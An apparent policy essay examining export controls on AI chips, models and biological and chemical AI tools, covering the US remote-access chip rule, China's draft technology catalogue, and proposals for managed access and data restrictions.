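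The parameters are hard to choose. A threshold based on training operations couldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because they share an underlying model. A score on a hacking test couldn't either, if the testers removed the safeguards first. Yet the government treated the two versions differently on 26 June, and it released Fable 5 to everyone after Anthropic improved the filter. To reflect those decisions, an entry would have to describe how well the safeguards work and who has access. Export classifications normally describe the item itself, so a 0Y521 entry would suit a file of weights better than a service whose filters can change every week.

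### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

BIS returned to hardware in November with a rule on remote access. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before. "Super Intelligence" in the press release's title means artificial intelligence, because an executive order had changed the official term.

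The rule addresses a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips, but under BIS's old opinions they could rent the same chips in a third country. New section 744.24 requires a licence if an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

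TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, the threshold is 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Running constantly at full speed, these chips would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore covers customers who rent far less computing power than they would need to train a leading model in a reasonable time, including many who only want to run one.

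Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts data centres together if they function as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An owner that starts using them to serve these customers above the threshold needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

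The rule doesn't declare remote access to be an export, and Wiley says in its alert that the rule narrows BIS's old position without completely overturning it. This fits poorly with the June letter. If letting a foreigner use a model on a server already counts as exporting the model, it's hard to see why BIS needed to base a new rule for rented chips on the movement and use of the hardware. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier data-centre arrangements were legal could be challenged.

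A separate part of the rule controls exports by destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. A Malaysian hospital group buying its own chips is not exempt, even if it plans to use them harmlessly.

BIS justifies the rule partly by the danger that rented computing power could support models for developing weapons of mass destruction. However, the data-centre licence depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power, not on any weapons purpose. BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which product or video to show someone next, because they "do not pose the same national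 security threat".

This exemption makes a hardware rule depend partly on how the chips are used. Suppose two Chinese companies each want to rent 1,000 identical chips in Japan, one to recommend shoes and the other to train a chatbot. Only the chatbot project would require a licence. BIS has therefore accepted that what a customer does with AI can matter more than the hardware it uses, at least when a large commercial use seems harmless.

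The test requires a licence for every use above the threshold except the one that BIS has named as safe, whereas most proposals for application controls restrict only named dangerous uses. Doubtful cases therefore need a licence. If a Chinese company used the same 1,000 chips to read hospital scans, the data centre would need a licence, although that work is no closer to weapons than selling shoes.

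Drafting an exemption for a harmless use is easier than defining every dangerous one, but someone still has to check how customers use the chips. A customer could use the same machines to recommend videos during the day and train a general model at night. The operator would have to notice the change, but may see little of what its customers run. The boundary may also be unclear within a single product, since a company can build a recommender on top of a language model and use that model for other things.

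The exemption is harder to defend because BIS's own reasons for the rule include the threat of "weaponized disinformation", and a social media recommender determines which posts millions of people see. BIS may have meant to distinguish ranking videos for profit from running a propaganda campaign, but the same system can be used for both. For Chinese internet companies that rent chips abroad, the definition of a commercial recommender may matter more than the threshold. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

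## China's tiered proposals and draft export catalogue

China proposed limits on AI exports a month before BIS restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A few of the AI entries are application controls, including a ban on exporting certain agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built for defence work. Other entries depend on a model's size, its training data or the hardware behind it.

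### The technology catalogue and the dual-use regime

The draft would amend a catalogue of technologies that China has published since 2001. According to the Ministry of Commerce (2025), which revised the catalogue in July 2025, nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporters need a licence for a restricted one. For technologies that aren't in the catalogue, companies only have to register their contracts.

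China controls dual-use items under separate rules, based on the Export Control Law of 2020. These rules cover goods and services as well as technology, and combine a control list with a catch-all for unlisted items. Officials can also apply these rules to a single country. In January 2026, the ministry banned all dual-use exports to military users in Japan, for military purposes there, or to anyone else whose work would strengthen the Japanese military (Jiang, Xiong and Shi, 2026, *The Normalisation of China's Export Controls*).

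The catalogue serves broader purposes. The ministry's *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) allows bans that protect national security, public morals, human health or the environment, among other grounds. Until July 2025 it banned exports of traditional Chinese building techniques. In August 2020 the ministry added speech recognition and technology that analyses data to recommend content, to "safeguard national economic security", according to the Taipei Times (2020). The Trump administration was then forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American operations of its video app TikTok, and China apparently restricted the recommendation technology for its commercial value. Six years later, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from its chip-rental rule because it saw less danger in them.

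The ministry's 2023 catalogue and its *Announcement on Adjusting the Catalogue* (2025) both put dual-use technology under the separate export control system. Software specially designed for a listed part of an enrichment plant therefore belongs in the dual-use regime. AI that writes malicious code is harder to place, because both armies and ordinary security companies can use it. CSET (2025) counts the catalogue and China's two dual-use lists as the three major documents on controlled exports, so an AI company may have to check all three.

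The catalogue covers only the technologies it describes. If it doesn't mention toxicity models, selling one to a foreign maker of nerve agents falls under the dual-use catch-all control instead.

Before October 2026, the ministries had been shortening the catalogue. The 2023 revision cut it from 164 entries to 134. In *Changing with the Times*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024) expected the cut to help AI companies doing business abroad, but warned that makers of high-performance drones faced tighter limits. The July 2025 changes left 132 entries. If each of the 40 new technologies becomes one entry, the draft would enlarge the catalogue by about 30%.

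### Chen Bing's tiers and Huang Li's negative list

Chinese scholars had argued for graded controls over the previous few years, mainly because of open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes this debate. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented the most developed scheme in May 2026, at a roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court.

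Chen's proposal would require developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology only to file it with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face substantive export controls. Developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would release it only within a strictly controlled group.

Chen's tiers sort technology by its importance to the state. A frontier model could need an assessment even if it were useless for weapons work, while a small program for designing toxins might need only a filing, unless officials recognised it as a security matter. The tiers therefore can't replace a list of dangerous uses.

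Huang Li, another scholar, has proposed something closer to such a list. Huang's "negative list" would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that someone could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the list does not mention nuclear weapons or military uses in general.

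Huang's test is based on capability and apparently sets no minimum amount of uplift. That matters most for the part about vulnerabilities, because in Anthropic's comparison, models less capable than Fable 5 found the same flaws. Read literally, Huang's rule could stop companies from publishing almost any good programming model. The part about weapons would be narrower in practice if regulators asked, as California does, whether the information is already public.

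Chinese scholars have also drafted complete AI laws. The best known is the Model AI Law, from a group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It would create a negative list of AI products and services that need a permit, chosen by how much harm their misuse or theft could cause. Officials could put weapons-related AI on that list, but the test isn't specific to the four fields. Cheung and Wang stress that the draft is independent academic work that neither the legislature nor the State Council requested.

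Scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a shorter "basic law" that states principles and leaves the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). Any special rules for nuclear or chemical AI would then probably come in those regulations.

Some people in China don't see published weights as a serious danger. A senior engineer at the AI company Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest Chinese models at a scale that would threaten the country. The United States has enough, but it already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for large cyber campaigns or military use by a rival state, but less reassuring for a would-be poisoner, who needs to run the model only long enough to get a few answers.

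### What Announcement No. 48 would control

By July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the ministry consulted chip companies as well.

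In its October announcement, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) lists 40 technologies. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, grouped under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Another 12 concern solar power and five biomedicine. The ministry would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. It explained its reasoning in answers to journalists, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn reprinted in *Two Ministries Plan to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the numerical thresholds from the annex.

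| Technology | Proposed rule | What triggers it | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance agents specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | Intended use, plus performance | Application |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Ban | Function | Application |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | Function | Application |
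| Large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Ban | Training data | Data |
| Leading large models | Licence | 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Size or rank |
| Advanced agents | Licence | Steps, tools and number of agents | General capability |
| AI chip design at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Licence | Technical features of the chip | Hardware |
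| Clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips | Licence | Number of chips | Hardware |

### The entries based on use

The ban on code-generating AI is a straightforward application control because it names a harmful function and covers programs of any size. The ministry says such AI could attack defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might get hold of it.

The draft would require a licence to export vulnerability-discovery technology instead of banning its export, which makes sense because defenders need it too. A licensing officer could allow a sale to a foreign bank's security team and refuse one to a hostile intelligence service. The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them works best for specialised products. A general programming model can do both, so its developer would need to know whether the ban covers every model that can write exploits or only tools made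 for that purpose. The ministry says most entries have specific technical indicators, which may settle this for some products.

The wording of the entry on agents for defence and government suggests that it covers agents used in China's own infrastructure, defence industry and government offices, rather than AI supplied to foreign armies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly describes the entry as covering agents that serve key national infrastructure and national defence. On this reading, the main purpose is to keep sensitive systems from leaving the country, since an agent that helps to run China's power grid could reveal a great deal about the grid to a foreign buyer.

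That makes the ban a poor substitute for non-proliferation rules. Suppose a Chinese company built a new targeting agent for a foreign army and had never supplied it to anyone in China. If the entry covers only China's own defence, the ban wouldn't apply, and the government would have to rely on its dual-use and arms export rules. If the entry covers defence work anywhere, the company couldn't sell the agent even to a friendly army, because a prohibited technology can't get a licence. An exporter would want the final text to specify which meaning applies.

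None of the AI technologies the ministry picked out in its answers concerns the design of nuclear or chemical weapons. The ministry gave some attention to biological weapons risks in the biomedical part of the draft, where it proposes banning exports of certain technology involving pathogenic microorganisms on the grounds of human health and national biosecurity.

The pathogen ban controls biological know-how, whether or not AI is involved. A model trained to design viruses wouldn't fall under it merely because of its subject, though it might if it contained or produced the technique listed in the entry. The ban could also keep foreign doctors from getting a technique they needed during an outbreak. The ministry promises automatic licences for public health emergencies, humanitarian relief and joint research abroad, but only for restricted technologies. As described, these licences wouldn't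 cover banned pathogen techniques.

### The entries based on size, rank and data

A model qualifies as leading if it meets any one of three criteria. The first is the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that American officials and legislators have used, the second is a parameter count, and neither refers to weapons.

The third, which is more unusual, requires a licence for a model whose capability is at a "globally leading level". The annex defines this as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. This may be the most important of the three. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China has 5% of America's computing power, so a Chinese company might reach the top ten without coming near 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

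A ranking also adjusts as models improve, whereas a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as training gets cheaper. If competitors overtake a Chinese model, its developer can export it unchanged, provided it stays below the other two thresholds. This makes some sense, because foreigners who can already get ten better models gain little from an eleventh. But public evaluations mostly measure general ability. A model could rank third at programming and fiftieth at chemistry, and the exporter would have to work out which ranking counts. A specialised biological model might never appear on a mainstream ranking.

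For agents, the annex lists the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps, to run at least 60 agents at once and to use at least 200 tools. These thresholds measure complexity, so a shipping company's scheduling system could exceed them, while a simpler system that ordered nerve-agent precursors would not. A developer could also stay below the 60-agent threshold by capping its product at 59, and a customer could still exceed it by running two copies.

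The ban on models trained on core data is based on a category in China's Data Security Law, which covers data that concerns national security, the most vital parts of the economy, and major public interests. Weapons research would presumably qualify, so the ban could keep some nuclear or military models in the country. It would also cover a harmless forecasting model trained on sensitive economic records, but not a chemical weapons model trained on publicly available foreign papers.

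### Open models and remote access

The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Suppose a Brazilian bank wants to use one of China's leading models. If the bank sends its questions to the Chinese company's servers, the company needs no licence. If the bank wants the model installed on its own machines, the company has to apply for one. If the company runs the model on its own cloud in Brazil, it can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control. The rule doesn't cover apps, websites, software subscriptions or lightweight versions that run on a customer's device.

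BIS took almost the opposite position in June 2026, when it treated remote use of Anthropic's models as needing a licence. China's approach is clearer for companies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) lists the exclusion of remote access among the draft's main features. This approach does little to prevent misuse by customers, since a hacker can get help from a model without possessing it. But the ministry's answer concerns restricted models, so a company selling access to one of the banned malicious-code tools couldn't safely assume that the same exclusion applies.

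The draft controls do not cover technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper. A new open-source release of a restricted model would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically and says companies could basically export as soon as they report. The newsletter AI Safety in China headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight".

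The ministry is therefore much more permissive than the scholars. Chen wanted a security assessment before the release of frontier open-source technology. Under the draft, a developer could apparently publish a top-ten model after a formality, even if the model could help with the biological or chemical weapons on Huang's list. A bank that wanted a private copy of the same model would need a licence, which takes longer, although it could download the model after an open release.

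The rules make more sense as industrial policy than as an effort mainly to contain dangerous capabilities, because open release wins users for Chinese technology. Officials may also believe that the bans on hacking tools and core-data models remove the worst dangers before any release. Whether the bans do so would depend on whether they cover general models with the same abilities.

### The registration duty

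One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and exports already under way on that date must be registered too. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a technology is covered.

Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It also applies when a foreign party gains ownership of the technology or control of the company that owns it, so a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI start-up could require registration. The ministry can add other cases by notice, a power somewhat like BIS's is-informed letters.

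The company states on the form who will receive the technology, where it is going, what it is for and roughly how much the deal is worth. It doesn't have to wait for approval. The answers about use could be the most useful part for a government that wants to write narrower rules later, since they would show which exports are even close to sensitive work.

Companies have already begun to comply. Token Runner reports that on 23 October the AI developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. This suggests that companies read the duty as covering open releases too.

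Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries hadn't issued an amended draft or a final catalogue by 28 October, and the announcement sets no date for one. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### Security and economic motives

The ministry says its main reason is security, including preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. It also points out that the other major economies already have export controls, and describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) also emphasises the government's concern about "misuse and abuse".

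The economic motive is equally clear. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the country now exports technology as well as importing it, and that the catalogue has to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also mentions protecting core technologies alongside national security. AsiaOne presents the draft as part of China's competition with Washington.

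The solar entries support the economic explanation. One would restrict engineering technology for polysilicon production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The ministry correctly argues that solar technology has growing uses in space, defence and unmanned equipment, but the threshold measures industrial scale, and a foreign army would probably not need such a large factory to power its drones. The ban on malicious-code AI fits the security explanation much better, and the entry for leading models fits either explanation.

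Cheung and Wang's account of China's open-weight strategy helps explain the generous exceptions. Chinese developers have little computing power, so they benefit when programmers elsewhere improve their models, and domestic chipmakers can adapt their products to published weights. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept the standards that come with them. The draft offers extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries joined as founders in July 2026.

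China's wider arms control policy has a similar tension. In November 2025 the State Council published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, which treats military AI as a new field for international rules, alongside outer space and cyberspace. It also defends developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes and criticises export restrictions that go beyond what non-proliferation requires. Beijing can point to its exceptions for open releases and remote access as evidence that it follows this principle. Other governments could reply that requiring a licence for any model in the world's top ten, whatever its use, is the kind of restriction the white paper criticises.

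## Biological and chemical AI tools

In biology and chemistry, governments have to weigh the risk of weapons against the value of new medicines. A biological AI model, trained mainly on data such as protein or DNA sequences, might help one laboratory design a vaccine and another make a virus more dangerous. At a January 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some experts worried that chatbots make biological knowledge available to more people, including malicious ones. Others focused on specialised design tools, which may let skilled scientists do more harm.

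A chatbot can also operate the specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, focuses on tools that help design organisms or plan experiments, especially when an AI agent runs them. It leaves out many tools that only classify data or check its quality. A licensing rule could make the same distinction, although an exporter may not know which other tools a customer will connect to the product.

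### What the control lists already cover

The Australia Group's lists are the starting point for export controls on biological and chemical items. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) calls them de facto international standards. The group has 42 member countries plus the EU, and many other countries copy its lists into their own law. Members regularly add equipment. In December 2024, BIS brought automated peptide synthesizers, which build short chains of amino acids, under US control along with a toxin and a chemical (*Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions*, 2024).

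Most entries describe chemicals, organisms or machines, but a few cover software. The United States has also unilaterally added laboratory instruments because of the data they produce.

| US entry | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1D390 | Process-control software specifically configured to control or start production of listed chemical precursors | Australia Group |
| 2B352.j | Automated machines that make or assemble long strands of DNA or RNA | Australia Group |
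| 2D352 | Software designed for those machines that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data | Australia Group |
| 3A069 | Certain advanced flow cytometers, cell sorters and mass spectrometers | United States alone |
| 3E069 | Technology to develop or produce the 3A069 instruments | United States alone |

ECCN 2D352 comes closest to a control on biological AI. It covers software that is both designed for a listed DNA machine and able to turn a digital sequence into a working piece of genetic material. The entry would probably cover an AI agent that takes a scientist's request, writes a DNA sequence and runs the machine. It probably wouldn't cover a protein-design model that produces a text file, even if the customer then sends the file to a DNA manufacturer.

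BIS explained that people could use such software to make pathogens and toxins without obtaining a controlled organism. One public commenter objected that "capable of" ignores a product's purpose, and that an exporter may not know everything its software can do. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens would have been far too narrow. The control's scope is still manageable because the software must also be made for particular machines. Without that condition, "capable of" could cover almost any general chatbot that writes DNA sequences.

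The entry is also a rare case of quick agreement among supplier states. BIS proposed it in November 2020, and the Australia Group adopted it in May 2021 through a silence procedure, under which a provisional decision stands unless a member objects by a deadline. The US rule took effect that October. The process was much smoother than the dispute over intrusion software, but members had already listed the machines and only had to add the software that runs them.

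The entry was still in force in April 2026, according to BIS's *Control Policy*. Exporters need a licence for every destination outside the Australia Group, and BIS decides case by case whether the software would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon. The chemical entry, 1D390, works the same way. It could cover an AI controller configured to run a precursor plant, but not the toxicity model from earlier sections, which controls no equipment.

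### The January 2025 rule on laboratory equipment

BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) restricts some instruments partly because their data could train AI. It controls flow cytometers, which measure several characteristics of individual cells at once, if they have at least 26 detectors or are specially designed for spectral analysis. It also controls mass spectrometers specially designed for top-down proteomics, the study of whole proteins.

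BIS worries that these instruments generate large amounts of high-quality biological data that countries of concern could use to train AI for military purposes. It mentions human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, synthetic materials inspired by biology and "possibly biological weapons". The rule therefore addresses military competition as much as disease. Its reasoning also involves more steps than that of the May 2025 statement on AI chips, since an instrument produces data, the data is used to train a model, and the model might contribute to something dangerous.

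The rule requires a licence to ship the instruments to any country outside a group made up mostly of American allies, but a licence exception covers shipments to many other countries. The rule mainly affects exports to countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS reviews applications for several of them, including China, with a presumption of denial.

The rule exempts instruments that American regulators have cleared as medical devices or excused from clearance, provided they are on the official device list. A hospital in Shanghai can therefore buy a cleared cytometer to diagnose leukaemia, while a research institute in the same city would probably not get a licence for an uncleared model with 30 detectors. The number of detectors does not indicate what a laboratory studies. The same instrument could produce data on tumour cells or on a pathogen, and the exporter needs a licence in either case.

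BIS expected about 1,170 additional licence applications a year, requiring about 580 hours of work in total, or about half an hour each. This estimate covers completing the form and excludes the time a laboratory spends waiting for an answer.

Foreign competition is a more serious problem. USCBC (2025), a trade association for American companies doing business with China, told BIS that one Chinese firm had published details of a 64-channel cytometer and another offered a 38-channel one. If those instruments work well, Chinese researchers can collect the same data and American manufacturers lose sales. The association asked BIS to change the limits to exclude products available in China.

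The equipment rule took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump returned to office. Because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, it binds exporters from that date unless BIS changes or withdraws it. In February 2025, WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) concluded that most of the Biden administration's late export rules appeared to be unaffected by the Trump administration's regulatory freeze.

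### What the Australia Group has said about AI

A multilateral entry would avoid some of the problems of a purely American rule. Australia Group members have discussed AI since at least June 2024, when they considered it alongside DNA synthesis and automation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024). They have not announced a list entry for AI models.

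The chair's statement from the Australia Group (2025) plenary in Sydney reported that participants discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks". The statement from the Australia Group (2026) plenary in Paris repeated the sentence almost word for word. At both meetings, participants made other updates to the group's control lists and discussed controls on intangible transfers, such as sending technology electronically.

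The group meets in private, so its experts may have gone further than its public statements suggest. But members would find it harder to agree on AI models than on synthesizer software. They would have to describe a dangerous model precisely enough for a company to recognise it, and many of the models they worry about are already free to download. China is also outside the group, although it could copy an entry into its own list.

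### How many biological models are dangerous

In their Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, rated 57 leading AI tools for biology by their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the tools received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern. Some of these can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 received "Amber", which calls for individual assessment.

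About half of even these leading tools fell into neither category, so the index supports controls on some biological tools but not on the whole field. The ratings are expert judgements about what a tool could contribute, and a Red rating doesn't show that anyone could use the tool to make a working weapon.

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open, which severely limits what an export list could achieve. Listing them would have no effect unless BIS also narrowed the exemption for published software, and even then people abroad would keep the copies they already have.

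Safeguards are also rare. In a 2025 survey of 375 biological models, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found that about 3% had any. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a model that predicts crop yields or sorts images of healthy cells may not need safeguards. The share of Red tools with safeguards would be a more useful number.

Two studies from early 2026 measured how much chatbots help beginners, with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested beginners on computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

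*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory study that randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with chatbots or with only the internet on tasks resembling parts of ordinary virus research. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

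The gap most likely exists because laboratory work requires practical skill that beginners can't quickly get from text. However, so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect, and participants used models that are now more than a year old. Neither study tested specialised design tools, and the published trials provide almost no evidence about a trained virologist using a Red tool, which is a very different case from a beginner using a chatbot.

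Security experts are nonetheless worried. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise about a fictional pandemic in which attackers had used AI. According to NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, technical and counter-terrorism experts found the scenario plausible, and the exercise concluded that existing security regimes couldn't deal with such threats. The exercise is useful evidence of expert opinion, but its participants started from a scenario in which the attack had already worked. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) more cautiously describes the size and practical relevance of AI's effect on misuse as contested.

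### Access for verified users

NTI has proposed managed access, in which developers restrict each tool according to its risk. Anyone could use a low-risk tool, but for a riskier one the developer would check who the users are and whether they have a legitimate need. The developer would decide who gets access, and no government licence would be needed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May 2026 that the company was expanding access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health. OpenAI argues that defenders should benefit from powerful AI first. Under this arrangement a private company decides who counts as a defender, whereas an export licence would let officials who can consult intelligence agencies decide.

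Vetting users also doesn't show how dangerous the version they receive is. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, found that developers have mostly evaluated their standard public products and have evaluated trusted-access programmes less consistently. Those programmes may need closer testing because a company may relax its safeguards for approved scientists. An attacker who stole an approved account could then get more help than an ordinary customer. GovAI wants developers to evaluate these programmes specifically, which would give the EU's AI Office better information for its oversight.

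Managed access works only if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. A government could require managed access for future Red tools, but academic groups build many of these tools and may not have the staff or money to run a secure service and vet applicants.

Other proposals leave access open until a tool reaches a risk threshold that officials have set in advance. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) sets out an "if-then" framework that links particular hazardous capabilities to policy responses, which would give developers warning of when restrictions might apply. Someone would still have to detect that a tool had reached a threshold, and RAND's planned observatory could help by tracking new tools continuously. RAND would publish summaries and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments, since a public ranking of the most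 dangerous tools would also help attackers.

Hattab would start with the researchers. Their universities and other institutions would identify a project's possible misuses, weigh them against its benefits, and repeat the review as the work changed. These reviews can cover a tool before its release, even if it never leaves the country. But a university that wants the publication and the grant is less independent than a licensing office.

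### Controls on the most sensitive data

A biological model depends heavily on its training data, so a government could restrict the data rather than the models. In early 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and other institutions proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for this purpose in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Most biological data would stay open at the lowest level. Controls would be stricter for data that could teach a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, such as new measurements connecting a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Governments would back the restrictions, and legitimate researchers could apply for access.

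The levels resemble those that laboratories already use for handling dangerous organisms, so biologists can easily understand them. The scheme is also better targeted than the January 2025 equipment rule because it restricts data based on what the data describes, not which instrument produced it. However, it can do little about data already in public databases. It would matter more over time if future models need new experimental results that only a few laboratories can produce.

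In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some of the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The team worked with the companies on a fix and put its most sensitive data under the control of IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides whether an applicant has a good reason to see it. This shows that an independent body can manage requests for one project's data, but not that it could do so for a large part of biology.

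Developers can also leave sensitive data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, voluntarily excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for its open genome model, Evo 2. As intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. Other researchers later reported that further training could restore some of the missing ability, so exclusion makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

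The evidence for chatbots is somewhat more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology text relevant to weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge through up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question, so the method offers less protection when an agent can search for documents.

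China's governance frameworks also call for this kind of exclusion. It is useful for an export regime because the safeguard stays with the weights when someone downloads them, unlike a filter on a company's server.

### Why chemistry has had less attention

The best-known demonstration of risk came from chemistry. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described how they used a commercial drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules, as an exercise for a conference on weapons threats. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and molecules on no control list.

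The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The scientists didn't make any of the molecules, and a model's score doesn't establish that a substance is stable, practical to produce or as poisonous as predicted. But the experiment gave a concrete example of why a list of named chemicals isn't enough without the Chemical Weapons Convention's broader test of intent.

Policymakers have concentrated on biology, largely because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person, which makes the worst plausible biological attack much larger than the worst chemical one. Executive Order 14110 reflected this priority by setting a separate computing threshold for biological models but not for chemical ones.

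Institutions are also stronger for chemical weapons than for biological weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects industrial plants and can investigate alleged attacks, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Governments already control many chemical precursors.

Another reason may be that chemical data is difficult to learn from. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) explains that the datasets are mostly small and differ widely, and that laboratory results depend on unrecorded conditions. In one large collection of chemistry text, the biggest dataset is about three million times the size of the smallest. Chemists also rely on tacit knowledge, such as recognising early that an experiment is going wrong.

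This protection could weaken. Alampara and colleagues argue that general-purpose models are better than specialised ones at combining scattered information. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes systems that already connect language models to chemical tools and laboratory robots, and warns that such systems could link scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

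Some chemists have called for regulating only a narrow class of advanced chemical models. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, made a similar case for biology, proposing that governments require evaluations only of models trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive data. A chemical version would exempt the many small models that predict whether a compound dissolves or how it reacts. Regulators would have to define "advanced", and size alone would be a poor guide, since the 2022 experiment used an ordinary commercial model.

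The OPCW has so far studied AI without regulating it. It held a global conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and a temporary working group of its Scientific Advisory Board took up the subject in 2025. One of its researchers presented the work of its research laboratory, the ChemTech Centre, to the Australia Group's 2026 plenary. The organisation is mainly interested in how AI could help inspectors and how it might help someone evade them. It doesn't license exports, so any control on chemical models would have to come from its member states.

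### The cost to medical research

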